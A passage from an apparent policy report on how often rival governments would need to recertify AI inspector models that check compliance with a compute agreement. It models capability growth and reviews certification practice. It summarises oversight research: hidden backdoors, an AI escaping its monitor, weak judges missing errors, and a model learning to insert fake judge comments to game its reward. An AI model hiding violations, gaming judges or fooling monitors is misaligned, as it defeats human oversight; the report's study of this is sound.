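It is less clear whether the trend carries over to work that requires judgement. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined, but those three focus on mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. An inspector sealed inside a host's facility might work under similar restrictions.

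METR's November update also included tasks that called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the institute expects of its employees.

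*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from the ECI and METR's data with those that OpenAI and Google measured in their own everyday work. At 80% success, the projected horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections did. If hiding a violation is more like this messy everyday work than like a benchmark task, hosts may be getting better at it more slowly than the headline doubling time suggests.

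None of these measures shows directly how well a model detects concealment. Detection depends on the abilities of both the inspector and whoever is hiding something from it, whereas a time horizon or an index score describes one model working alone. AuditBench measured detection of planted behaviour, but it used a single auditing agent, so its results can't show how detection changes as the gap widens. METR (2025) has set out to find scaling laws for how the effectiveness of automated monitors changes with factors such as the capability of the models involved. The parties to the agreement could also measure this by giving inspectors of different ages the same logs, doctored by newer models. Until someone does that, D can only stand in for the rate at which detection gets harder.

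### Three values for D

For planning, D is the number of months in which the time horizon of the best models doubles.

| Estimate | D | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 months | The whole frontier moves at Anthropic's recent pace |
| Middle | 4 months | METR's figures of 4.3 months since 2023 and 3.6 months in November 2026 |
| High | 8 months | Progress slows, or hosts get better at concealment more slowly than models improve on benchmarks |

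The low value comes from the 29 points a year in METR's data on Anthropic. That pace is possible, but public scores up to August 2026 did not show the whole industry moving so fast. The high value is somewhat longer than METR's 6.5 months for the period since 2019, but shorter than the ten months from applying the same 5-point conversion to the ECI's growth of 6 points a year among models without reasoning. Frontier capability might also double this slowly if developers agreed to hold back.

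The middle value is the best starting point for an inspector that has to judge what newer models can do. The high value would suit one that mostly checks records, if the parties have evidence that hosts are not quickly getting better at hiding violations. The choice matters because, over an 18-month certification lag, the frontier would advance by a factor of about 5 (a little more than two doublings) if D were eight months, and by a factor of 512 (nine doublings) if D were two months.

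The parties should therefore estimate D again just before the freeze date, as it may have changed a good deal since the talks began. They should base the estimate on several models from at least the previous year, because the uncertainty about a single new model can be larger than a year's progress.

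## How to calculate a recertification interval

The recertification interval (I) depends on four quantities. The certification lag (L) is probably between 6 and 36 months, and the doubling time (D) between 2 and 8 months. The inspector's capability gap when it is frozen (g0) would be about two doublings for an open-weight model if D is four months and the frontier includes unreleased models. The tolerable gap (G) is the hardest to estimate, because nobody has measured it for a real inspection.

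### The service-life formula

While the inspector stays the same, the frontier gains one doubling every D months. The capability gap t months after the freeze date is therefore

g0 + t/D

The inspector is good enough until this gap reaches G, which happens (G − g0) × D months after the freeze date. Certification takes up the first L of those months, and the service life is what remains:

S = (G − g0) × D − L

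The difference G − g0 is the inspector's headroom, the number of doublings by which it can fall further behind before it fails at its task. If L is at least the headroom multiplied by D, the inspector is out of date on its first day.

To avoid a gap in coverage, the parties need a successor in service before S runs out, so the interval I can't be longer than S. They start a new certification every I months and each one takes L months, so on average L/I certifications are under way at once.

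Under the formula, cutting a month from L adds a month of service, and raising G by one doubling adds D months. A model that is seven months behind the frontier on its freeze date loses as much service as one whose certification takes seven months longer.

### A worked example

Suppose the inspector has a headroom of 2.5 doublings and D is four months. It goes out of date ten months after its freeze date. If certification takes six months, the inspector can serve for four, and the parties must renew it about three times a year. They will have 1.5 certifications under way on average. They will also have to freeze each successor two months before its predecessor enters service, so they can't use lessons from the predecessor's inspections to choose or train the successor. If certification takes twelve months, the inspector goes out of date two months before it is due to start.

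An inspector model stays in service much longer if the frontier advances more slowly. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about the January 2026 update. At that rate, the same headroom would last 17.5 months, which leaves 11.5 months of service after a six-month certification and 5.5 after a twelve-month one. Governments that used the old figure to plan around a six-month certification would get four months of service instead of the 11.5 they expected.

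Even the statistical uncertainty in the newer figure matters. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary summary, gives METR's fitted doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days, or 3.4 to 5.2 months. With a headroom of 2.5 doublings and a six-month certification, the service life could be 2.5 to 7 months.

When approval takes very long, there is little point in calculating an interval, because the inspector will be far behind the frontier before it starts work. If certification took four years, as long as Open Skies members spent on their camera rules, and D were four months, the frontier would advance by 12 doublings, a factor of 4,096, in that time.

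### Low, middle and high values

The next table combines the low, middle and high estimates of L and D, with all times in months. A negative service life means the inspector is already out of date by that many months when it enters service.

| L | D | Doublings during certification | S with a headroom of 2.5 | S with a headroom of 6 | Headroom needed for a year of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
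| 6 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.75 | 14 | 42 | 2.25 |
| 18 | 2 | 9 | −13 | −6 | 15 |
| **18** | **4** | **4.5** | **−8** | **6** | **7.5** |
| 18 | 8 | 2.25 | 2 | 30 | 3.75 |
| 36 | 2 | 18 | −31 | −24 | 24 |
| 36 | 4 | 9 | −26 | −12 | 12 |
| 36 | 8 | 4.5 | −16 | 12 | 6 |

With a headroom of 2.5 doublings, the inspector has a useful life in only three of the nine cases, not including the middle case. To serve for a year in the middle case, the inspector would need a headroom of 7.5 doublings, so it would still have to work when the frontier's time horizon was about 180 times as long as on the freeze date. Six doublings would give six months of service, with three certifications always under way.

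The rows for a D of two months are somewhat too favourable, because faster progress would reduce the headroom as well as the time each doubling takes. An open-weight model that starts eight months behind the frontier is two doublings behind if D is four months, but four behind if D is two months.

### How often a weaker overseer succeeds

The best evidence about G comes from experiments in which a weaker model tries to catch a stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models in four games, each between an overseer and an opponent.

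In Mafia, five villagers try to work out through discussion which other player is secretly killing them. In Debate, a judge reads an argument between two models defending opposite answers and decides which is right. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious change in a working program and another has to notice it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third decides what happens.

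Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. They then fitted lines relating skill in each game to general ability and used them to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points above it in general ability.

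| Game | Estimated success across a 400-point gap | As general ability rises, the overseer's skill | As general ability rises, the opponent's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | rises | rises more slowly |
| Debate | 51.7% | rises | hardly changes |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | rises slowly | rises steeply |
| Wargames | 9.4% | rises | hardly changes |

These rates are low, and a single inspector would do no better. They assume a chain of overseers with the best number of steps, in which the weakest model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The figure for Debate is much higher than the others partly because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time.

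The estimates are also extrapolations to a 400-point gap, because the models' ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers told them to deceive instead of training them to. There is no established way to convert Elo points into doublings of the time horizon, so the results can't supply a value for G directly.

The last column of the table matters more for a fixed inspector than the success rates. The inspector's skill stays the same after the freeze date, so only improvement by the side trying to evade it can make it obsolete. In Debate and Wargames, the more capable models were hardly any better at defeating the overseer. If that held for hiding a training run, an inspector could fall many doublings behind without missing more violations. Stronger models did win more often in Backdoor Code, but mainly because more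 of their backdoors worked. The overseer was just as likely to notice a working backdoor written by a strong model as one written by a weak model.

### Errors that become harder to see

Later work on checking answers is less encouraging. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each judge all the others' solutions without seeing the correct answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B recognised 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

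Weaker models tended to make obvious slips, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger models more often made one early mistake and reasoned consistently from it, so the result looked sound. GPT-4o judged solutions from strong models only slightly better than a model with 7 billion parameters did. The formula assumes that a newer inspector restores the headroom, which may not always be true.

The judges still accepted nearly all of the correct solutions, and slightly more of them when a stronger model had written them. An inspector that became outdated in the same way would rarely accuse an honest host. It would find more and more hosts compliant, including those cheating, and neither government would see anything odd in the results. The errors in the solutions were unintentional, though, and a host deliberately hiding something might be harder or easier to catch.

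### Turning detection rates into a tolerable gap

The parties could estimate G from their own tests. On the Elo scale, a fixed rise in the opponent's rating always divides the odds of winning by the same factor. If each doubling of frontier capability raises a host's skill at concealment by a similar amount, the odds that the inspector detects a violation fall by a constant factor, k, per doubling. Then

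G = log(starting odds ÷ lowest acceptable odds) ÷ log k

Suppose an inspector level with the frontier detects 99% of violations (odds of 99 to 1), and the monitor requires at least 90% (9 to 1). The odds can then fall by a factor of 11. G is about 3.5 if the odds halve with each doubling, and about 10.7 if they fall by only a fifth.

Giving inspectors of different ages the same doctored logs and measuring the drop in detection between them would give k for that task. Either government could run this test years before a freeze date, because it needs no treaty or secret records. The test would not cover concealment methods that nobody had yet invented, which is a reason to use a somewhat lower G than the one calculated from it.

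### Why G is large for checking records

An inspector that compares logs with a declaration has the declared figures and an agreed rule, which seems to matter more than its capability. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gave nine models the simple monitoring task of deciding whether a personal detail stated by an assistant belonged to a different customer. In the easiest version, the assistant gave the wrong kind of value, such as a blood group instead of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case, but the models averaged 60.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. More capable models were not noticeably better, although nine models are too few to rule out a small effect.

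Telling the models what to check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. In a related test, models that could see the customer's true details but had no rule for comparing them scored 68.2%. With both the details and the rule, all six models Xu tested got every case right. An old inspector model could probably compare a declared total of chip-hours with the logged one just as accurately.

Checks with several conditions give a similar result if ordinary software combines the findings. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model only to extract simple facts from an agent's records, such as a flight's arrival date and a hotel booking's start date. A logic solver then checked the facts against the rules. On tasks in which agents might fake their results, judges that used only a language model were right 78% to 85% of the time about agents with 7 billion parameters,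 but only 62% to 71% of the time about agents with 72 billion. *FormalJudge*'s accuracy stayed between 91% and 96%, and was almost as high with a small judge as with a large one.

The method was less accurate where the rules were partly implicit, scoring from 64% to 82% on a set of everyday tasks such as ordering food and booking travel. The answers counted as correct came from a vote among three leading models, so they may contain errors.

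A rule protects only against the violations it covers. When Xu's monitors compared two runs of the same request, a check on the relevant field caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response. A check on the whole response caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but it also flagged 75.7% of the clean responses. A host whose AI tools improved would probably look for a kind of violation the agreed rules did not mention, so G is large for the listed violations but could be much smaller for the rest.

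Some violations leave no trace in the records at all. Xu uses a standard result in statistics to put an upper limit on what any monitor can achieve from a single record. If V measures how much the records of honest and cheating hosts differ, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), then the monitor's average accuracy on the two groups is at most

1/2 + V/2

When V is 0, even a perfect inspector can only guess, so a newer model would not help. The parties would need to collect different records.

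### Why G is small for judging a stronger model

An inspector judging what a stronger model can do has no declared figure to compare with. It has to think of suitable tasks, get the model to perform at its best and recognise a good answer, and all of these become harder as the capability gap grows. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports an experiment with more than 600 pairs of models, in which attempts to get past a model's safeguards succeeded far less often once that model was more capable than the attacker.

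Deliberate underperformance is especially difficult to prove from a single test because it is a difference between how a model behaves in two situations. The inspector would have to run the model several times under different conditions without the model detecting this, and a more capable model would presumably be better at detecting it.

The following values of G are judgements, chosen to show how much the task matters. D is assumed to be four months, and the inspector is assumed to start two doublings behind. Service lives are in months.

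| Task | Assumed G | S if L is 6 | S if L is 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare logs with a declaration, using agreed rules | 10 | 26 | 14 |
| Piece together a hidden training run from many small jobs | 5 | 6 | −6 |
| Judge what a stronger model can do | 2 | −6 | −18 |

For the last task, an open-weight inspector's gap on the freeze date already equals the assumed G, so even instant certification would be too slow. For the first task, 10 is probably cautious, but the parties may not be able to use all of the service life it gives. After an 18-month certification and 14 months of service, the host would have had the weights for 32 months, and a separate limit on how long any version may stay in use could well take effect before then.

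One inspector model could do all three tasks, but its certificate for each task should have its own expiry date. The parties could then let it keep checking logs after its certificate for harder work expires.

### How the format of an inspection changes G

An inspector can cope with a larger gap if another capable model points out what it might have missed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged a stronger model's solutions to programming and logic problems, with or without a critic. The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings, on a measure that counts both wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected, and made no difference in the other two. It helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of repeating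 them.

Results with other judges are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people and AI models about little-known scientific topics before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, and GPT-5.2's rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though this drop could be due to chance.

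The parties would therefore have to measure G for the exact inspector and format they intend to use. If they later added a critic, the old value would no longer apply, even though the inspector's weights had not changed.

### When growth speeds up or jumps

The formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the time horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that keeps accelerating. But estimates of D have fallen since then, so the parties should check how a further fall would change the interval.

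If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take about

D × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1

If D starts at four months, 2.5 doublings take about 9.3 months instead of 10. A six-month certification then leaves a service life of about 3.3 months instead of 4, which is a small loss compared with the uncertainty in D.

The loss is much greater over longer periods. In the middle case, where L is 18 months, headroom of 7.5 doublings would normally last 30 months and give a year of service. With the same acceleration, it lasts less than 22 months and gives less than four months of service. If the acceleration never stopped, no amount of headroom could last longer than 40 months.

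Sudden jumps are harder to plan for. A jump of one doubling at any time before the inspector expires shortens its service life by D months. In this example, that is four months, the inspector's entire service life. Claude Opus 4.6 may have been such a jump. Cotra notes that it came only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon, though very uncertain, was 1.3 doublings longer, twice the increase expected with a D of four months.

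Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 proved much too low. It gave only a one-in-five chance of a horizon above about 40 hours, roughly what the best models had reached by November. A planner could allow for such surprises by calculating S with a D from the fast end of the range and using the result to set I. With the confidence interval that Metavert reports, the planned service life in the worked example would fall from four months to 2.5.

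### When doublings are the wrong measure

Some doublings may not reduce detection, and part of the growth in measured time horizons may not be real. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, usually because the model had exploited a flaw in the scoring. If much of the recent growth came from such exploits, the inspector would fall behind in real ability more slowly than D implies. However, the skill of exploiting scoring flaws is close to what a host would need to fool an inspector.

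An inspector can also become useless without any doubling if the host trains a model against it. Google DeepMind researchers studied a similar case in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker, frozen judge accepted its answer. As training went on, the judge accepted more answers, but its verdicts became less accurate. The model learned to insert fake comments from the judge, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its answers contained them. An even weaker judge failed sooner. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer, but only when the researchers limited the length of the critic's comments, because otherwise the critic learned to fool the judge too.

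Kenton and colleagues expect this problem to be worst when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found that the judge's own quality may matter more than the gap between judge and model. Wang trained two very small models to satisfy various frozen judges, nearly all at least as large as the model they judged. The best judges, 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers, while the others accepted 76% to 99%. In one comparison Wang chose in advance, a judge with a larger lead over its model was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a better judge with a smaller lead.

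If this also holds for large models, an inspector frozen in 2029 might last longer than one frozen in 2027, even if both had the same gap on their freeze dates. Wang had only 12 pairings and could not formally separate the two explanations, so adding this to the formula would be premature.

Inspectors that read a model's internal activity can also fail simply because the model is updated. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained small classifiers to detect things like harmful requests from the internal activity of two open-weight models, then froze the classifiers and updated the models. Compressing the models caused a serious drop in accuracy in about 2% of cases. Ordinary further training caused one in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, even though it did not make the models more capable in any way that D would capture. Classifiers that detected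 personal information were the most fragile, with serious drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for those that predicted refusals.

A host that retrains its models every few weeks could therefore disable this kind of inspector, perhaps without meaning to, long before S ran out. Duan could repair every classifier that needed it by realigning the model's internal activity with the original, without newly labelled examples. But even this small repair changes the approved system, so the parties would need to agree beforehand whether it requires a new certification.

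## Ways to shorten certification, and what each costs in trust

Two American schemes already certify software that its makers keep changing, one for cryptographic modules (the hardware or software components that encrypt data) and the other for medical devices that use AI. Both now save time partly by letting makers release some changes before the regulator has examined them. Two rival states would find this much harder to accept.

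### Cryptographic modules and FIPS 140-3

US federal agencies must protect sensitive data with cryptographic modules that meet the FIPS 140-3 standard. An accredited laboratory tests each module, then a programme run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reviews the laboratory's report. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) reports that testing and validation have recently taken up to two years, while software makers now release new versions within weeks or months.

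Much of that time was spent waiting. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Amazon security module, compiled from daily copies of the official list, shows that the module spent 377 days in the programme up to June 2026. It spent 329 of those days waiting for a reviewer, 25 under review and 23 in the exchange of comments with the laboratory.

The queue was at its worst in 2024. The average wait that May was 728 days, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. The programme responded by issuing interim certificates after its reviewers had checked only that the laboratory's report was complete, as NIST's *Caveats* explains. These certificates lasted two years instead of five, but a maker could extend one to the full term by submitting a follow-up report for proper review.

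Testing companies disagree about how much this helped. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* called the queue "much improved" by late 2024 but said the lighter review gave less assurance. Lawlor (2025), presenting for the testing company Lightship Security, said the measure had not significantly shortened timelines. Lawlor estimated that about 15 people were handling 236 modules, and counted seven new certificates in August and September 2025. At that rate, clearing the 236 modules would have taken more than five years.

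The wait for a reviewer has since become much shorter. NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 181 entries on 30 November 2026, down from about 200 in early September, according to sec-certs' *Modules In Process*. Only 13 of the 172 modules shown were waiting for a reviewer. Nine of these had waited less than five weeks, and the other four, all from SK hynix companies, had waited since 2025. About 70 were under review, and the programme and the laboratories were working through comments on about 70 more. That stage can require additional testing, according to NIST's *Modules In Process*.

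Validation takes months even when the queue is short. Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, reported that the company SafeLogic had submitted a module on 19 May and expected a certificate before the end of the year. More than six months later, the official list still showed it at the comment stage.

The programme aims to shorten certification partly by automating it. Software works out which evidence each type of module needs and immediately notifies the laboratory if something is missing. Celi and colleagues still want a human reviewer to check that a submission makes sense, for example that nobody has submitted a network switch as a software module.

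Faster reviews don't solve the problem of security patches. NIST says on its project page that agencies should install patches promptly, but that a patch can change a module so that its certificate no longer applies. Agencies then have to choose between keeping a certified module with a known flaw and using a patched one that isn't certified.

FedRAMP (2025), the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, generally prefers the patched module. Its policy lets cloud providers follow an "update stream" of patched versions if they can show that each new major version goes to the validation programme within six months of release. Bouncy Castle (2025), which makes such modules, began offering patches under this policy and described them as permissible if the cryptographic functions stay the same, but FedRAMP usually prefers a patched version even if those functions have changed.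 A note added in October to FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) excludes new algorithms because nobody has ever validated them.

Two rival governments would face the same choice if someone found a fault in an inspector model already in use. FedRAMP can favour the patch because it has little reason to suspect the module's maker of sabotage. A government offered a patch by its rival would have to consider that the patch might be sabotage.

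### Change-control plans for AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI medical device get approval for future changes along with the device itself. The maker submits a predetermined change-control plan, and any change that follows the plan needs no new application. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for this in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices two years later.

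A plan has three parts. The first describes each intended change specifically enough for the maker to test it. The second is a protocol for how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, measure its performance against limits fixed beforehand, and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

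For example, the maker of a program that detects lung nodules in CT scans could plan to retrain it on more scans, or to make it work with another manufacturer's scanner. The plan could not include turning it into a program for diagnosing heart disease, because the product must keep its intended use. If a new version fails the agreed tests, the maker can't release it under the plan. Changing the plan itself usually requires another review.

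Few devices have used this option so far. By July 2025 the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries. Most predated the final guidance, and only a small minority are known to have an authorised plan.

Under an FDA change-control plan, the maker of a device runs the tests and decides whether the new version has passed. The FDA can accept this because it can inspect the company, demand its records and act against an unsafe device. Rival governments have no such powers over each other, so both would have to run the tests under a change-control plan for an inspector model. The plan would still save time, because they would have agreed on the permitted changes and the pass marks before anyone knew the results.

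### Certifying the training recipe

The parties could approve a recipe for training inspectors, so that they would not have to investigate each new model's origin from scratch. The recipe would specify the starting weights, the code, the rules for selecting data and every setting, including the random numbers that determine the order of the data. For each new model, the parties would check the new data and confirm that the trainers had followed the recipe.

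Brotz recommends step-by-step checks for equipment, and this would extend them to training. One of Brotz's examples is checking compiled software against its source code. The compiled file can vary with the compiler and its settings, and a trained model can similarly vary with the chips used, because small numerical differences build up over many steps. If the engineers control these differences, both sides can repeat the training and compare hashes of the resulting models. Otherwise the two sides have to accept some variation, and a saboteur could hide a change within it.

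Scher and Thiergart discuss repeating part of a declared workload in a data centre that every party trusts, which they call "a tall order". An inspector model's training would be easier to check. If both sides already have the starting weights, data and code, each can repeat the training on its own computers.

The other side would need to repeat the whole training run, because checking a random sample could miss a small alteration. Suppose the trainers save the weights at regular points, dividing the run into 1,000 segments, and the other side repeats 50 of them at random. It would have about a 95% chance of catching a saboteur who had altered 60 segments, but only a 5% chance if the saboteur had altered one. As few as 250 malicious documents can corrupt a model, so altering a handful of segments might be enough. Repeating the full run should be affordable if the parties only train an existing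 open-weight model further, but it could be very expensive if they train a model from scratch.

In the middle estimate of the certification lag, L, the search for planted behaviour takes four months, and a recipe check might shorten it by one month. The check would save little time on accuracy and leakage tests, because a recipe written in good faith can still produce a model that is inaccurate or leaks. For example, Duddu and He's training against leaks made one model leak more on one task. The parties would also have to trust the starting weights, because the recipe does not cover how they were made.

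### Certifying only the difference

If a successor model differs from its predecessor only in its weights, the parties could keep their approval of the sealed machine, the program that restricts the answers, and the wording of the question. The new weights would still need a full set of tests.

Running the successor on the same machine could save more time than any other measure here. Inspecting the hardware is the longest step, taking five months in the middle estimate. For a machine they have already inspected, the experts could probably finish in about a month by examining the seals, comparing new radiographs with the old ones and recomputing the hashes.

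The monitor would have to trust that nobody had altered the machine while it was in the host's building. Comparing it with the original records should reveal most changes, though perhaps not a carefully modified chip. A more capable model may also need more memory, so the parties would need to plan ahead, for example by giving the first machine more capacity than the first inspector requires.

The experts can also compare the old and new models to decide where to look. If both models examine the same 10,000 test logs and agree on 9,950, they can concentrate on the other 50. But this comparison would miss a hidden trigger that appeared in none of the logs.

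A change-control plan for an inspector could combine these ideas, for example by allowing retraining on new log formats with the approved recipe, as long as the new version detects at least as many violations as the old one and leaks no more information. The plan would not cover a new starting model, an additional answer or a new type of inspection, much as FedRAMP's update streams do not cover new algorithms.

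### Starting the successor early

Overlapping certifications can prevent a gap in service, but they do not shorten L. The Go programming language's cryptographic module follows this kind of schedule. Go's *FIPS 140-3 Compliance* says that Google has a contract with the company Geomys to arrange validations at least once a year.

The first version of the Go module entered the official process in May 2025 and received its certificate about 11 months later. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for the module shows that its successor had joined the list a week before that. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026) describes a setting called "certified", which selects the approved version and will move to later ones as they receive certificates. An AI agreement could similarly switch to newly certified inspector models automatically, unless it lets either party refuse a renewal.

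The Go schedule has little slack because an 11-month process takes almost all of a yearly cycle. The second version was still at the comment stage in mid-November, nearly seven months after it joined the list.

Overlapping certifications requires little new trust, but it needs more staff and can spread mistakes. If three certifications run at once, a fault in the shared recipe or test cases could affect all three successors before anyone discovers it in the inspector already in service.

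### Provisional approval

An inspector could enter service with provisional approval while the experts were still searching it for planted behaviour. The search and the disputes that follow it take seven months in the middle estimate, so provisional approval could bring the start of service forward by at most seven months.

The host and the monitor would face different risks. A host can't recover a secret once it has leaked, so it should finish its own checks before any real inspection. The monitor can sometimes correct a false "compliant" later. To make this possible, the host would keep sealed copies of the records and give the monitor their hashes, and a fully approved inspector would re-examine the same records. The monitor might still learn of a violation several months late, when the forbidden model could already be in use.

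Provisional use of an inspector could also start at sites where a missed violation would do little harm. Similarly, according to the Go Blog, certain regulated environments already accept modules still awaiting NIST's review.

NIST's interim certificates remain active until the programme finishes its follow-up review, however long that takes. A provisional approval between rival governments should instead have a fixed end date, because a government that benefited from a weak inspector could prolong the review to keep it in use.

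### A standing joint test laboratory

A permanent laboratory with staff from both sides would mainly remove waiting. It would have test logs, secure rooms and working equipment ready before the freeze date, and its staff would remember how they settled earlier disputes. Open Skies members needed only about four months to approve a type of camera they already knew. For an inspector, a laboratory might save a month each on accuracy and leakage tests, disputed findings and installation.

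A permanent certification body would have to be large enough to handle all the certifications under way. The cryptographic programme was also permanent, and it still developed a queue of about two years. Officials who know each other well may also become reluctant to report an awkward finding, especially if it would delay a deadline.

The laboratory would be a valuable target for spies because it would store the secret test cases. Anyone who obtained them could prepare a candidate that passed the tests but failed on other logs. Each government could guard against this by keeping some cases at home and revealing them only after the freeze date.

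### More computing time and better tools

An inspector can do better work with the same weights if it has more time to reason, runs several times or uses better software. This can lengthen the service life by raising the tolerable gap, G, but it doesn't shorten L.

If errors are independent, a majority vote across repeated runs improves detection only when each run has a better than 50% chance of detecting a violation. With 11 runs, the vote raises a 70% chance per run to about 92%, but lowers a 40% chance to about 25%.

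The parties could instead act on a single warning, which would raise detection in the second case to more than 99%. But if each run also had a 1% chance of accusing an honest host, 11 runs would produce at least one false accusation about 10% of the time. In practice, the gains would be smaller, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes and a planted trigger would affect every copy.

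Tools such as a program that adds up chip-hours are easier to certify than new weights, since both sides can read the code. The model and tool still need testing together, because a tool may lead the model to behave differently. The parties could also certify the inspector from the start for a range of computing budgets, perhaps up to 100 times the initial one, and test it at several points in that range. They could then increase the budget as the frontier advanced without a new certification, but they would have to trust that the model behaved as well at the untested budgets in the range as at the tested ones.

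### AI testers and machine-checked proof

AI systems could write test logs, try to extract secrets and search for planted behaviour, running thousands of attempts at once. But an AI tester may be incompetent or corrupted. If the two governments had to certify it jointly, they would need another tester to examine it, then another to examine that one, and so on.

The two governments can avoid much of this regress because they have to agree only on the inspector that will read the host's records, not on the AI that tests it. A candidate inspector based on an open-weight model contains neither side's secrets, so each government can test a copy at home with whichever AI it trusts most, including models it would never show its rival.

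Neither side has to trust the other's tester when it finds a fault. If an American system finds a phrase that makes the inspector return "compliant", Chinese experts can check the result by entering the same phrase into their own copy. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because its value depends on how good the tester was. Each government would have to decide how far to trust its own system, and should be especially careful if the tester and the candidate descend from the same model, since they might share a flaw.

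AI testers might cut another month from the search for planted behaviour. They would shorten disputes less, because people would still have to decide whether a strange result was an attack, a harmless quirk or a reason to reject the candidate.

Machine-checked proof removes the need to trust the AI that wrote the proof. The AI writes it in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the rules. Each government can use its own checker. An AI could prove that the program controlling the inspector's output can release only the agreed answers, or that the tool for adding up chip-hours adds correctly. People would still have to check that the proved statement is the one they need, and a proof about a program wouldn't protect them from a chip that runs it incorrectly.

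The method does not work for the inspector's judgement, because nobody knows how to define a hidden training run exactly. Even with a definition, nobody has a practical way to prove how a network with billions of weights will behave on every possible log. The parties still have to rely on tests for this part.

### What a combined package would gain

With an 18-month certification lag, an inspector meant to piece together a hidden training run from many small jobs has a service life of −6 months, meaning it is obsolete six months before it is certified. This uses the earlier assumptions that G is 5, D is four months and the inspector starts two doublings behind the frontier.

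The next table applies the measures above to a successor that uses its predecessor's machine. Times are in months and, like all the other figures for an inspector, are estimates.

| Step | Middle estimate | With the package | Source of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy and leakage | 3 | 2 | The laboratory has its tests ready |
| Search for planted behaviour | 4 | 1 | The recipe check and AI testers save 2; 1 moves into provisional service |
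| Settle disputed findings | 3 | 1 | The laboratory and agreed pass marks save 1; 1 moves into provisional service |
| Inspect the hardware with the model loaded | 5 | 1 | The experts check only for changes to the old machine |
| Install, run a trial inspection and sign | 3 | 2 | The laboratory's staff know the site and the procedure |
| **Certification lag (L)** | **18** | **7** | |

If more computing time and better tools also raise G by half a doubling, the service life becomes (5.5 − 2) × 4 − 7 = 7 months. The whole package adds 13 months of service life, 11 from the shorter lag and two from the larger tolerable gap. The parties would need to renew the inspector every seven months, with one certification always under way.

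The monitor would have only provisional assurance for the first two of those seven months. If it refused provisional approval, L would be nine months and the service life five months. The first inspector would gain less, because the experts would have to inspect its new machine in full. With provisional approval, the first inspector's L would be 11 months and its service life three months.

The package would not be enough if the frontier moved much faster. If D were two months, an open-weight model would start four doublings behind, and its service life would be (5.5 − 4) × 2 − 7 = −4 months. The package would also be insufficient for an inspector that has to judge what a stronger model can do. For that task, with D at four months and G raised from 2 to 2.5, the service life would still be −5 months.

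## What happens when a certificate runs out

The parties have to agree in advance what happens if an inspector model's certificate expires before a successor is in service. Without a default rule, a government that benefits from a weak inspector can try to keep it in place by refusing to approve its successor.

### What a government can gain from delay

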